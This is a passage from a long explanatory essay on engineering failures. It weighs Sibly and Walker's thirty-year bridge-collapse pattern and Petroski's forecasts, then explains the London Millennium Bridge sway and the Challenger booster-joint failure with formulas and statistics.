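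The collapse supports Sibly and Walker's idea about scale, since latticing that was adequate on ordinary columns became the weakest part of very large ones. It is harder to show that engineers had forgotten a limit, because nobody had known it in the first place. The commission said that the profession did not yet know enough about steel columns to design such a bridge economically, though it could build a safe one by using much more metal. Engineers later did that. The critical column in the replacement had 2.3 times the cross-section of the original, and the whole bridge weighed two and a half times as much. A second accident killed 13 men in 1916, when a casting broke as they were lifting the central span, but the replacement opened in 1917 and still stands.

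### The box girders of 1970

A steel box girder is a long hollow tube welded from plates. Engineers liked it because it is light for its strength. Two box girder bridges, one at Milford Haven in Wales and the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne, collapsed during construction in 1970.

Like columns, thin plates can buckle when squeezed along their length, rippling out of their plane. The stress that makes a flat plate buckle is proportional to the square of the ratio of its thickness to its width, so a plate twice as wide buckles at a quarter of the stress. Sibly and Walker blamed small errors in the shape of the plates together with residual stresses from welding. A weld shrinks as it cools and pulls on the plate around it, so part of the plate is under compression before it carries any load. Small flaws of this kind can use up much of a thin, wide plate's margin against buckling, though they do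 little harm to a thick, narrow one.

Britain responded to the box-girder failures by changing its procedures as well as its theory. Hazel McDonald, Scotland's chief bridge engineer, writes in her foreword to Fish's *Bridge Failures and Lessons Learnt* (2025) that the failures led to a system of technical approval, with independent checks whose thoroughness depends on how complex the bridge is. The Canadian government had earlier proposed that a second engineer check Cooper's work at Quebec, but withdrew the idea when Cooper objected that this would make him "a subordinate, which I cannot accept".

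### Scale and forgetting

Sibly and Walker made two claims about causes, and the evidence for them is uneven. One is that a change of scale can make a neglected factor important. Elementary mechanics supports this, as the column shows, and so do the failures of Quebec, the box girders and Tacoma. The Dee supports it if the girder buckled, and the Tay supports it only weakly.

Similar failures can happen when engineers change the construction method instead of the size. In his AISC article, Petroski mentions the welded Liberty ships of the Second World War, some of which broke apart in conditions that would not have threatened riveted ships.

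The other claim is that engineers had forgotten the limits of their methods. Tacoma strongly supports this, because later designers had removed Roebling's safeguards against wind. At the Dee, Stephenson had little time to forget anything, because he was extending his own earlier practice. At Quebec, nobody yet understood very large steel columns, so there was nothing to forget. Forgetting explains one of the five collapses well, and engineers can exceed a method's limits without having forgotten them.

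The series also does not show how often bridges fall for these reasons. In a 2018 article in Engineers Ireland, Brady described Wardhana and Hadipriono's study of 503 bridge failures in the United States between 1989 and 2000. Water was the main cause of 53 per cent, mostly through floods and the erosion of foundations. Collisions accounted for 11.7 per cent, overloading for 8.8 and deterioration for 8.6. Design errors accounted for 2.6 per cent, or about 13 bridges, and there is no reason to think all of those involved a new kind of behaviour.

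Most of the 503 were ordinary bridges, with an average age of more than fifty years. Only eight of them failed during construction, whereas three of the six bridges in Sibly and Walker's series fell before they were finished. An owner of a thousand ordinary road bridges should worry much more about river damage than about new failure modes, but the series is more relevant than the American averages to someone designing the longest bridge of its type.

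Blockley (1977) gave a simpler explanation in *Analysis of Structural Failures*, published in the same journal volume as Sibly and Walker's paper. He scored 23 major accidents on a list of possible contributing factors and concluded that various human errors were the main causes. This need not contradict Sibly and Walker. At Quebec, Cooper did not know how his columns would behave, but he also refused to test them, and a different consultant might have stopped work in August. Sibly and Walker's emphasis on unwitting mistakes understates the engineers' fault there.

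### Is the interval real?

Sibly and Walker offered the interval only as "a point for discussion" and said it might be a coincidence. They speculated that thirty years might be long enough for a communication gap to open between one generation of engineers and the next.

The dates are certainly regular. Keep 1847 and 1970 fixed and place three other dates at random in the years between, and all four gaps will fall between 28 and 33 years about once in 2,100 tries. There are 295,240 ways to choose three different years from the 122 available, and 140 of them give gaps in that range. If the dates can fall at any moment, and the limits are exactly 28 and 33 years, the figure is about once in 4,000. The real dates would fail that stricter test, since the Tay and Quebec collapses were only 27 years and eight months apart. (These are new calculations and do not come from Sibly and Walker or from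 Petroski.)

Such odds would be impressive if someone had named the bridges and the range beforehand. Choosing the range afterward makes little difference. If the test is only that the longest and shortest gaps differ by no more than five years, whatever their length, the odds are still about one in 1,760.

The choice of bridges matters far more. Suppose ten accidents between 1847 and 1970 had been suitable for the list. There would have been 120 ways to pick three of them, and random dates would produce a regular series about one time in fifteen. With twenty suitable accidents, there would have been 1,140 ways to pick three, and random dates would produce, on average, about two regular series in every three tries. Sibly and Walker had 143 accidents to choose from, though only a fraction can have involved large bridges of an established type.

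Sibly seems to have chosen his cases for the way they failed and remarked on the dates afterwards, so he probably did not go looking for a cycle. But the regularity still depends on his judgements about which failures belonged. The Silver Bridge at Point Pleasant, West Virginia, collapsed in December 1967 and killed 46 people. According to UNC Charlotte, its designers hung it from chains of a new high-strength steel, with two bars in each link where an earlier bridge in Brazil had four, and a small flaw in one bar grew for almost forty years until the bar snapped. That sounds quite like a design extrapolated past a hidden limit. Adding it to the series would replace the last gap of thirty years with gaps of 27 and 3. There was a fair reason to leave it out, since only one other bridge in the United States used that design, so the type was hardly established.

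The proposed cause of the interval is also doubtful. A gap between generations cannot explain the Dee, where one engineer was following his own practice, and it fits Quebec poorly, since Cooper was sixty when he took on the bridge. The types of bridge also overlapped. Engineers first used the cantilever principle in 1867, twelve years before the Tay fell, and suspension bridges are older than any other type in the series except perhaps the girder. This overlap conflicts with the rough summary in *Bridge into Troubled Waters*, an Alaskan science column from the Geophysical Institute, in which each disaster discredits one type and begins the interval for the next.

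### Petroski's forecasts

Petroski did more than anyone to popularize the pattern. In 1993 he added thirty years to 1970 and suggested that a major bridge would fail around 2000. He thought the most likely type was the cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run directly from the towers to the deck. European engineers had developed the modern form after the Second World War for spans of up to about 1,200 feet. By the 1980s engineers were building spans of more than 1,500 feet, and in the 1990s they were approaching 3,000. By the same reasoning, the early cable-stayed bridges would be the safest. The Geophysical Institute's column told Alaskans that their bridge at Sitka, finished in 1971, would almost certainly not be the one to fail.

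There were also warnings. The cables of many of these bridges had begun to shake in the wind, especially in the rain, when water ran down them in rivulets. Owners fitted raised ridges to break up the rivulets, tied cables together and installed dampers, which work like a car's shock absorbers. At the Dong Ting Lake Bridge in China, cables ten inches thick swung from side to side by up to four feet. Engineers fitted a damper to one cable, which stayed almost still while its neighbours swayed, and then fitted dampers to the other cables.

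The year 2000 passed without a disaster of the kind Petroski had described. In 2004 he warned in American Scientist that repairs to cable-stayed bridges had made engineers confident they could cure any vibration, though the aerodynamics remained poorly understood. He was right that curing a symptom proves little, since the authorities at Tacoma were treating a vertical bounce when a different motion destroyed the bridge. But the repairs could equally be seen as a success, because the owners responded to warnings, and Sibly and Walker's mechanism doesn't make collapse inevitable when people do that.

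Petroski's other answer was that the failure had already happened, on two footbridges that swayed under crowds, in Paris in 1999 and in London in 2000. Every earlier failure in the series was a collapse, but neither footbridge fell, so he had to widen the meaning of failure to include them. He thought they fit the mechanism well, because their designers had left out a sideways force that mattered little on older footbridges. They are much weaker evidence for the thirty-year interval, because Petroski added them to the list after the predicted date had passed.

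On 1 August 2007, the I-35W highway bridge in Minneapolis fell into the Mississippi during the evening rush hour and killed 13 people. Petroski told Discover soon afterwards, in *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*, that 2007 "might still be in the range", but that he had not studied the collapse in detail. The collapse came 37 years after the box-girder failures, and no earlier gap was longer than 33 years.

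The cause was a mistake in the original design. The gusset plates, flat pieces of steel that join the members of a truss, were about half an inch thick at the critical joints when they should have been an inch. Engineers Ireland reports that federal investigators blamed the thin plates together with recent increases in the load on the forty-year-old bridge. The collapse involved no new behaviour, and Brady writes that Petroski's 2012 book, *To Forgive Design*, left Minneapolis out of the series for this reason.

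Petroski (2016), in *"Good Enough" Bridges Aren't Good Enough*, seems to have changed his mind again. He named Minneapolis and Tacoma as the kind of failure that ends a long spell of complacency, and said that such spells last close to three decades. This is compatible with his previous position if the cycle is about careless engineers in general. But that is a different cycle from Sibly and Walker's, and almost any accident that involves a mistake would fit it.

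The Polcevera viaduct in Genoa, which collapsed in August 2018 and killed 43 people, does not seem to be the failure Petroski had predicted. It did hang from stays, and ENR's *The European Infrastructure* reported that some engineers suspected them. But The Economist's *Crumbling infrastructure is a worldwide problem* explains that the designer, Riccardo Morandi, had encased the steel tendons in concrete, and that only a few bridges of this kind exist. On an ordinary cable-stayed bridge, a damaged cable should be easy to see, and the others can hold up the deck if it breaks. The viaduct was 51 years old, and its operator had already invited bids to strengthen the stays. Age and hidden steel seem better explanations than a design extended too far, and the collapse was many years from the date Petroski forecast.

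The footbridge at Florida International University in Miami collapsed during construction in March 2018, killing six people. Fish writes that those responsible ignored plainly visible precursors. This recalls Quebec and supports Sibly's observation about neglected warnings. It hardly supports a thirty-year cycle, since it came eighteen years after London and forty-eight after the box girders.

No one seems to have published a new test of the thirty-year interval in the past two years, and bridge engineers have been concerned with other problems. Fish lists "overstretching of engineering understanding" as one of eight causes of bridge failure, alongside poor maintenance, errors in construction and environmental damage. The opening speaker at a colloquium on old and new bridges said that failures rarely have a single cause and usually come from design, construction, maintenance and decisions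 acting together (Dalton, 2026). The Tay and Quebec failures both support this view. *Poorly maintained bridges are a ticking time bomb* (2025), an Institution of Civil Engineers blog post, blames ageing structures, shrinking budgets and extreme weather.

Petroski moved the forecast to around 2030 and still thought a cable-stayed bridge was the most likely to fail. He did not expect better theory to prevent the failure. In the AISC article he argued that ambition and complacency are part of human nature, and he cited some engineers' view that if no structures ever failed, engineers would be wasting material on needless caution.

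ICE counts 66 fatal bridge collapses worldwide since 2000, or about two and a half a year. At that rate there will be about fifteen between 2028 and 2033, so a forecast that a major bridge will fail around 2030 is almost certain to come true. The forecast would be informative if it specified a long cable-stayed bridge and a kind of motion that its designers had not calculated, and if Petroski's followers agreed beforehand to count no other kind of failure.

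## The London Millennium Bridge, 2000

The London Millennium Bridge is one of the two footbridges that Petroski counted as fulfilling his forecast for 2000. It crosses the Thames between St Paul's Cathedral and Tate Modern. It opened on 10 June 2000, swayed alarmingly from side to side under its first crowds, and closed on 12 June. Nobody died. Within twenty months its engineers had reduced the sway so much that a crowd of 2,000 could barely move the bridge, though researchers were still arguing about the cause two decades later.

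### The push that designers left out

A person walking pushes down on a bridge about twice a second, once with each step. Each step also pushes the deck slightly sideways, left with the left foot and right with the right, so the sideways push repeats about once a second. Engineers measure these rates in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second.

Footbridge designers had good reason to worry about the downward push of people's steps. In 1831 marching troops brought down the Broughton suspension bridge in England, and armies have since ordered soldiers to break step on bridges. Designers also seemed to have good reason to ignore the sideways push. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) explains that this push is only about a tenth as strong, and that people in an ordinary crowd step at different times, so those pushing left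 should roughly cancel out those pushing right. This is true when the deck stays still, but it ignores how people respond when the deck starts to move.

Arup, the engineers, had to fit the bridge between the headroom that ships needed and a height limit near St Paul's, so they used very flat cables, which rise only 2.3 metres over the 144-metre centre span. Flat cables pull hard, as the formula for cable pull at Tacoma shows, here with a force of 22.5 million newtons, or about 2,300 tonnes. This pull supplies most of the bridge's stiffness and makes it about as stiff sideways as up and down. The centre span naturally sways at 0.49 Hz, the south span at 0.77 Hz and the north span at about 1.05 Hz. Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith of Arup wrote in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* that other footbridges have similar frequencies.

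Crowds had already made other bridges sway. In 1975 demonstrators were filmed making the Auckland Harbour Bridge, a conventional box-girder road bridge, move sideways at about 0.7 Hz. The Golden Gate Bridge swayed in 1987 when people packed onto it for its fiftieth anniversary. Belykh and colleagues also list a suspension bridge at Chester full of regatta spectators (1977) and a footbridge at Birmingham's exhibition centre (1990). Japanese engineers published a study of a swaying footbridge in 1993. Yet footbridge designers generally considered the highway bridges anomalies, according to American Scientist, and Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith say that most practising engineers had never heard of the problem.

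The clearest warning came a year earlier in Paris, when the Passerelle Solferino, an arched footbridge over the Seine, swayed by two centimetres on its opening day in 1999 and the authorities closed it. Before it opened, 150 people had danced on it to a beat designed to reveal any tendency to shake. The test may have used too few people, since a crowd of 150 would have shown almost nothing wrong on London's north span.

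### Counting walkers on the bridge

Up to 100,000 people crossed the Millennium Bridge on its first day, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. The deck swayed when the crowd was large and settled when people left or stopped walking. At worst, the centre span moved about 70 millimetres to either side. People held on to the handrails, which kept the movement from growing further. The bridge's vertical movement was within the limits its designers had predicted. On 11 June the authorities let fewer people on, but the swaying occasionally returned.

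Arup found descriptions of the effect in earlier publications but no measurement of the force involved, so nobody could calculate how to prevent it. The firm had people walk on moving platforms in laboratories at Imperial College and Southampton University. It also decided that only a crowd on the real deck would properly reproduce the conditions, and began those tests with 100 people in July 2000.

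Newland's *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* describes the later tests, which he followed as independent adviser to the trust that funded the bridge. The engineers first shook the empty bridge with a machine to measure its frequencies and damping. Then they had people walk back and forth across one span at a pace that matched its own sway, and added more walkers in stages. On the north span, which can hold perhaps 700 people, the movement increased only slightly until there were 166 walkers, when the deck suddenly began to sway so violently that the engineers stopped the test.

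The engineers used the movement of the deck to calculate how hard the walkers were pushing it. On average, each walker pushed in the direction in which the deck was already moving, and the force grew with the deck's speed:

sideways force per walker = k × sideways speed of deck

A damper's force grows with speed in the same way, but it resists the movement. The walkers' force drove the movement, so they supplied negative damping, as the wind had at Tacoma.

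### The critical number

A bridge has a fixed amount of ordinary damping, and each walker cancels a little of it. When the walkers cancel all of it, any small sway grows. Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, Arup's full technical account, gave a formula for the number of people this takes:

critical number of walkers = (8π × c × f × M) / k

- c is the damping ratio, the bridge's own damping as a fraction of the amount that would just stop it from swinging back and forth after a push.
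- f is the frequency of the sway, in hertz.
- M is the modal mass, the mass that effectively takes part in the sway, in kilograms. It is less than the whole mass of the span because the ends hardly move.
- k is the constant from the crowd tests. Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, use 300 newtons for each metre per second of deck speed.

The formula comes from setting two forces equal. When the middle of the span moves sideways at speed v, the bridge's own damping resists with a force of 4π × c × f × M × v. A crowd of N people spread along the span pushes with a force of N × k × v / 2. The half allows for people near the ends, where the deck barely moves. The speed cancels out, so the limit is a critical number of people, regardless of how much the bridge is swaying. Below that number, the bridge's movement gives little sign of how near the limit is.

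*Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues, 2005) gives the north span a damping ratio of 0.0075, a frequency of 1.03 Hz and a modal mass of 113,000 kilograms. With these values the critical number is 8π × 0.0075 × 1.03 × 113,000 / 300, or about 73, less than half the 166 in the test.

Several things could explain the gap. Strogatz and colleagues note that adding people in steps overshoots the true limit, because sway grows very slowly just above it. But this can't explain so large a gap. If the limit were 73, a crowd of 166 would have doubled the sway about every eleven seconds, and the engineers would have noticed trouble much earlier. Low and Burnton report that the sway did not always start as soon as the crowd passed the limit, as if it needed a trigger such as a gust of wind. The damping ratio may also be wrong. Taylor, in *Damper Retrofit of the London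 Millennium Footbridge*, puts it at about 0.5 per cent, which lowers the critical number to 49, while Belykh and colleagues' simulations use a value equivalent to about 2 per cent, which raises it to 195. Because the damping is so low, a small error in measuring it changes the critical number a great deal.

### Thirty-seven dampers

Arup considered stiffening the bridge until it swayed at more than about 1.3 Hz, which the firm judged too fast for walkers to drive. This meant nearly tripling the centre span's frequency. Frequency rises only with the square root of stiffness, so the span would have had to be nine times as stiff, and stiffer still to offset the weight of the extra steel. Ordinary bracing under the deck would have added a few per cent. Extra piers would have obstructed shipping, and the owner refused to limit the number of people on the bridge. Powered actuators that counteracted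 the crowd's force could have controlled only one or two of the bridge's several patterns of sway and would have needed a guaranteed power supply.

The remaining option was damping. Arup designed for two people per square metre over the whole bridge, compared with a peak of 1.3 to 1.5 on opening day. Its tests showed that above about 1.8, people are too tightly packed to walk normally and push less. On the centre span, which is 4 metres wide, two people per square metre means 1,152 people. If the modal mass is half the span's 288-tonne weight, the formula gives a required damping of about 19 per cent, close to Arup's own figure of just over 20.

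The engineers fitted 37 viscous dampers, most of them hidden under the deck. In each one, a piston forces fluid through small openings, which turns movement into heat. Taylor, whose company made them, says they had to respond to movements as small as a fortieth of a millimetre, or the feedback would have started before they took effect. The company adapted a design it had used on satellites, with flexible metal bellows in place of sliding seals. Arup also added pairs of tuned mass dampers, which are heavy weights on springs that move against the motion of the deck. Four pairs act sideways on the centre span and 26 pairs act vertically. Arup had no evidence that crowds could set off the same effect vertically, but it included the vertical dampers as a precaution because other researchers thought this was possible.

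The damping of the sideways movements rose from 1 per cent or less to between 15 and 20 per cent. In a test on 30 January 2002, a crowd of 2,000 people crossed three times at different speeds, and the movement was typically less than a sixth of the agreed limit. The crowd was as dense as on opening day but less dense than the two people per square metre used in the design. The bridge reopened on 22 February.

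### Did the walkers fall into step?

Within three weeks of the opening, *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (Bridge Design & Engineering, 2000) reported Fitzpatrick's explanation that people had been walking in step. In Arup's account, a few people step together by chance and move the deck slightly. Others find it more comfortable to walk in time with the deck's movement, and their combined push makes it move more.

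Strogatz and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model that treats the bridge as a swinging mass and gives each walker a slightly different natural pace. Walkers adjust the timing of their steps in response to the sway, and adjust it faster when the sway is larger. In a small crowd, their steps stay out of sync. Past a critical number of walkers, those whose natural pace is close to the bridge's frequency fall into step with the bridge and drive its sway. Scientists had already used equations of this type, known as the Kuramoto model, to describe fireflies flashing together.

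The model produced the right sort of behaviour, including a sway of about 20 millimetres, as in the north-span test. It was weaker evidence about the critical number, because no one had measured how strongly people adjust their steps and the team chose the value that made the model agree with the test. They called this part of the model "much more tentative" than the rest and suggested checking it by testing single walkers on a moving platform.

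The physicist Brian Josephson had offered a different explanation four days after the opening. He compared the walkers to people standing up in a small boat, whose efforts to keep their balance make it rock more, and thought the crowd's stepping had little to do with the bridge's movement. John Macdonald, an engineer at Bristol, developed a similar idea in *Lateral excitation of bridges by balancing pedestrians* (2009). He modelled a walker as an upside-down pendulum, kept upright mainly by where the next foot lands, with no need to change the timing of the steps.

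Belykh and colleagues use two people whose steps mirror each other to explain how balancing can add to a bridge's sway. One is standing on the left foot and the other on the right, so their sideways pushes cancel. If the deck slides a little to the left during the step, one person's leg becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the other's leans further and pushes more. This leaves a small net push to the left, the direction the deck is already moving. A crowd of such pairs can make a bridge sway even if no two people are in step.

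They tested this in three computer models with up to 275 walkers. Walkers could not synchronise in the first model, could do so weakly in the second, and had a strong tendency to fall into step in the third. In all three, the sway grew rapidly once the total damping fell below zero, and any synchrony came afterwards. Some of the same researchers had earlier used the third model to support synchronisation as the explanation, but with crowds of fixed size. The order of events became clear only when they added people one at a time, as the engineers had in London.

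Evidence from real bridges also favours the balance explanation. Macdonald measured the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol while a festival crowd crossed it, and found it swaying at 0.53 and 0.77 Hz at the same time, neither of which matched the walkers' average pace. On the Millennium Bridge the crowd's sideways force kept time with the deck, but its vertical force stayed random, which is hard to explain if people were stepping together. Video of the opening shows people's upper bodies swaying in time, but Belykh and colleagues know of no footage of their footsteps doing so. Among nearly 30 bridges, the best study of synchrony found about a fifth of the crowd walking in time. Arup's own results had already raised a difficulty, because people would have had to halve their normal pace to match the centre span's 0.49 Hz sway.

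The balance explanation still assumes that walkers place their feet according to their speed relative to the ground. In simulations, such walkers make the bridge sway more, while walkers who judge by their speed relative to the moving deck can reduce the sway. Laboratory experiments with virtual reality give the assumption some support, and Macdonald and his co-authors argued for it again in *Pedestrian lateral foot placement and lateral dynamic instability of bridges* (2020). Walkers probably do synchronise to some extent once a deck is moving, which may add to the sway or limit it. Belykh and colleagues have good grounds for saying that synchronisation was probably not the trigger, but their evidence does not justify calling the synchronisation account "wildly inaccurate".

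### A repair that did not need the cause

Arup's repair worked although its explanation was probably wrong, because the constant k measures how hard people push a moving deck, whatever their reasons. Under either explanation, a crowd adds energy to the sway in proportion to the deck's speed, and dampers remove energy also in proportion to its speed. Stiffening the bridge would have depended much more on the explanation, because Arup based the frequency it hoped to exceed, 1.3 Hz, on how fast people can walk. Belykh and colleagues say it is potentially dangerous to assume that certain frequencies are safe, because people keeping their balance can make a bridge sway at a wide range of frequencies. Arup rejected stiffening because it was intrusive and slow, so it was partly lucky to choose a remedy that suited both explanations.

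Damping of 15 per cent is twenty times the 0.75 per cent in the worked example, so it raises the critical number for the north span from 73 to about 1,460, twice as many people as will fit. With this margin, the bridge would still be steady if the engineers were wrong about k in the formula by a factor of two.

The engineers could also test the real bridge up to the point of failure and then stop, because the sway died away when people stood still. At Tacoma, nobody could stop the wind. Nobody died in London, but that outcome was not guaranteed. In 2010, a crowded bridge over the Bassac River in Cambodia began to sway, and 456 people died in the panic that followed.

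The law is less reliable for other bridges. Arup measured k only between 0.48 and 1.03 Hz, and Low and Burnton suggest using 300 up to 1.3 Hz and zero above that. They mention a British standard that sets the limit at 1.5 Hz, but they know of no basis for that figure. Newland thinks sideways vibration is likely in lightly damped bridges below 3 Hz. A lightly damped bridge that sways at 1.4 Hz is therefore safe by Low and Burnton's limit but at risk by the other two.

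A designer who uses the formula does have to state how large a crowd the bridge can take. Low and Burnton describe a cycle bridge in Amsterdam whose designers did not expect many pedestrians and, after discussing it with the client, allowed for half a person per square metre, a quarter of the London figure. The choice is reasonable for a bridge that mostly carries bicycles, as long as whoever runs it keeps the limit in mind when a regatta or march draws a crowd.

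## The Space Shuttle's booster joints, 1981–1986

The owners of the London Millennium Bridge closed it within three days because it had moved in a way its engineers did not expect. After the Space Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, technicians took apart a booster rocket recovered from the sea and found that hot gas had burned a rubber joint seal it was never supposed to touch. But NASA, the US space agency, kept flying with the same type of joint and completed 22 more missions. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed on the *Challenger*, and all seven people aboard died.

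### How the joint was meant to seal

Two solid-fuel boosters supplied most of the Shuttle's thrust at launch. Morton Thiokol made them in Utah in steel segments and sent the segments by rail to Florida, where crews stacked them. Each booster had three joints assembled there, called field joints. At each one, the bottom rim of the upper segment (the tang) fit into a U-shaped channel (the clevis) on top of the lower segment. Two large rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, sat in grooves in the clevis and pressed against the tang. Putty on the inside was supposed to shield them from the burning fuel.

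According to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), the pressure at ignition was meant to push the putty outwards, compressing the air ahead of it until the air forced the primary ring into the gap between tang and clevis. If the primary ring leaked, the backup ring was meant to seal the joint in the same way.

Thiokol had borrowed the joint from the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built. On the Titan, the insulation of neighbouring segments fitted together so tightly that the single O-ring often took little of the pressure. On the Shuttle, only putty shielded the rings, and they took the full pressure. Thiokol also lengthened the tang to make room for the backup ring, which made it bend more easily.

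Thiokol calculated that the joint would close tighter under pressure. In 1977 its engineers filled a booster case with water, raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a firing motor, and found that the joint opened instead, by as much as 0.052 inches at the primary ring. They did not think this would cause serious trouble and planned no further tests. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. He reported that leaving the design alone was unacceptable, and in 1978 and 1979 he drafted memos objecting to it for his superior to sign. In the first, he warned of "catastrophic failure". NASA did not change the design, even though an O-ring manufacturer told Ray that the gap was larger than any in its experience.

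The gap finishes opening about 0.6 seconds after ignition, so a seal has to work fast. Rubber that has been squashed for weeks springs back slowly, and more slowly when it is cold. Thiokol tested this in 1985 by squeezing a ring between metal plates and then moving the plates apart at about the speed of the real joint. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not touched the metal again when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. Even on a warm Florida day, the rubber's spring could not reliably keep the joint closed, and the rings depended on gas pressure arriving early to push them into place. Cold interfered with that too. The Commission found that the rings in the joint that failed were probably squeezed so hard that they filled their grooves, which left no space for gas to get behind them.

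### How damage became acceptable

| Flight | Joint temperature | What engineers found afterwards | How NASA and Thiokol responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Did not report it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Calculated a maximum possible erosion and accepted the risk |
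| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F | Soot past the primary ring in two field joints, and heat marks on a backup ring | Called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F | A nozzle joint's primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches; its backup had lost 0.032 | Barred further launches, then waived the bar for each flight |

The calculation after 41-B became the main argument for flying. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and showed in a laboratory that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal, a margin of about 5 per cent. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches, so Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, could claim that the rings would tolerate two and a half times the worst erosion seen in a field joint.

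The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the report, attacked this use of numbers. Officials had said that 51-C had a safety factor of three because gas had burned only a third as deep as it would need to go to break the seal. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. Nobody would say that the bridge had a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The formula behind the calculation was also shaky:

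depth of erosion = constant × (heat reaching the ring)^0.58

Engineers had obtained the exponent by fitting a line to data for a similar material, and some measurements were twice or half the line's value. The ring in the 51-B nozzle joint then lost nearly twice as much material as the supposed maximum. Mulloy said the formula assumed a ring that had already sealed, and this one never had. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it was also suspect for the field joints.

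Part of the damage came from a safety check. After stacking the segments, crews pumped air between the two rings to check for leaks. Putty could hold back the air and hide a faulty primary ring, so NASA raised the test pressure from 50 pounds per square inch to 100 and later 200. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and these holes focused hot gas on the ring at launch. Nozzle joints were damaged on 12 per cent of flights after tests at 50 pounds, 56 per cent at 100 and 88 per cent at 200. The Commission reports damage to field joints on 56 per cent of flights at 200 pounds, but its flight-by-flight list shows damage on six of fifteen, or 40 per cent. NASA and Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, knew that the check made holes. They kept it because they wanted proof that each primary ring could seal, and the holes did at least let pressure reach the ring quickly.

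NASA continued to rely on the backup ring even after finding that it could fail. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup might not seal once the motor reached 40 per cent of its maximum pressure, and it reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the Shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so managers signed a waiver in March 1983, days before the next flight. In February 1985 the top-level review still accepted the damage from flight 51-C, partly on the grounds of "redundancy".

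After 51-B, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until engineers had dealt with a problem, and then waived it for six flights in a row. Senior NASA managers apparently did not know about the constraint. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the file on ring erosion, although the team it had set up to fix the problem was still working. When the Commission asked Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why he had proposed this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

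### The night before launch

The forecast for 28 January was far colder than for any earlier launch. Thiokol's engineers recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53°F (12°C). They chose that limit because it was the joint temperature on the coldest flight so far, and they had no calculation to support it.

NASA's managers had reasons for not accepting the recommendation. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the charts Thiokol faxed that evening contained data it had previously used to support launches, and gas had leaked past the rings on one flight at 75°F. Thiokol had also fired motors on the ground at 40, 45 and 49°F without damaging a ring, though it fired them horizontally and did not have to assemble them exactly as it would for flight. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's booster project director, testified to the Commission that the evidence about temperature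 was not conclusive, but that it suggested cold increased the risk and the launch would be far outside their experience.

The teleconference lasted two and a half hours, including about 35 minutes when Thiokol's people talked among themselves, Marshall's Stanley Reinartz told the Commission. During that break, Thiokol's senior managers reversed the recommendation without seeking the engineers' agreement. One of the managers was told to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The Commission concluded that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the written advice or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch.

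The argument about temperature went wrong partly because the managers compared only the flights with damaged rings. A link between temperature and damage appears when the undamaged flights are included, but the seven flights with damaged field joints, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, show no obvious pattern by themselves.

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
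| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–81°F | 20 | 3 |

The boosters from one of the warm flights sank, so nobody knows their condition. If damage had been unrelated to temperature, the four coldest of the other 23 flights would all have been among the seven damaged about once in 250 tries. All four cold flights came after NASA adopted the higher test pressure, which could also have caused damage, but the pattern holds among the fifteen flights at that pressure. All four cold ones had damage and only two of the eleven warm ones did, which would happen by chance about once in 90 tries. Both odds were calculated for this report from the Commission's list of flights. Anyone with the list of flights could have made the comparison that night, but according to the Commission neither NASA nor Thiokol had ever done so.

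In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the flight record before *Challenger* to fit a curve relating temperature to the chance of damage, then estimated how often damage would lead to the failure of both rings. They put the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13 per cent or more at 31°F (−1°C), and 2 per cent or more at 60°F. The true figure for 31°F could be quite different, because that temperature is 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data. The estimate for 60°F is better supported. At a risk of 2 per cent a flight, NASA would have had a 38 per cent chance of losing a Shuttle in 24 flights. Waiting for a warm day would have made this launch much safer, but the joint would still have been dangerous.

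The air temperature at launch was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch, and the coldest part of the joint that failed was at about 28°F. Smoke puffed from that joint within a second of ignition. A flame appeared there at 58 seconds and burned through to the large external fuel tank, and the Shuttle broke up at 73 seconds.

### What 24 safe flights could show

Managers had taken comfort in the Shuttle's record. How much comfort can an unbroken run of successes give? Suppose every flight has the same chance of disaster, p, and that one flight does not affect another. The chance of n flights without a disaster is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly look for the largest p that would still produce such a run one time in twenty, and treat anything higher as ruled out with 95 per cent confidence:

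upper bound on failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 24 flights without a loss, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 12 per cent, so the Shuttle's record was compatible with an average of one disaster every eight or nine flights. For a longer run of n flights without a loss, the bound is close to 3/n. Supporting a claim of one failure in 100,000 flights would therefore take about 300,000 flights without a loss, or more than 800 years at one flight a day.

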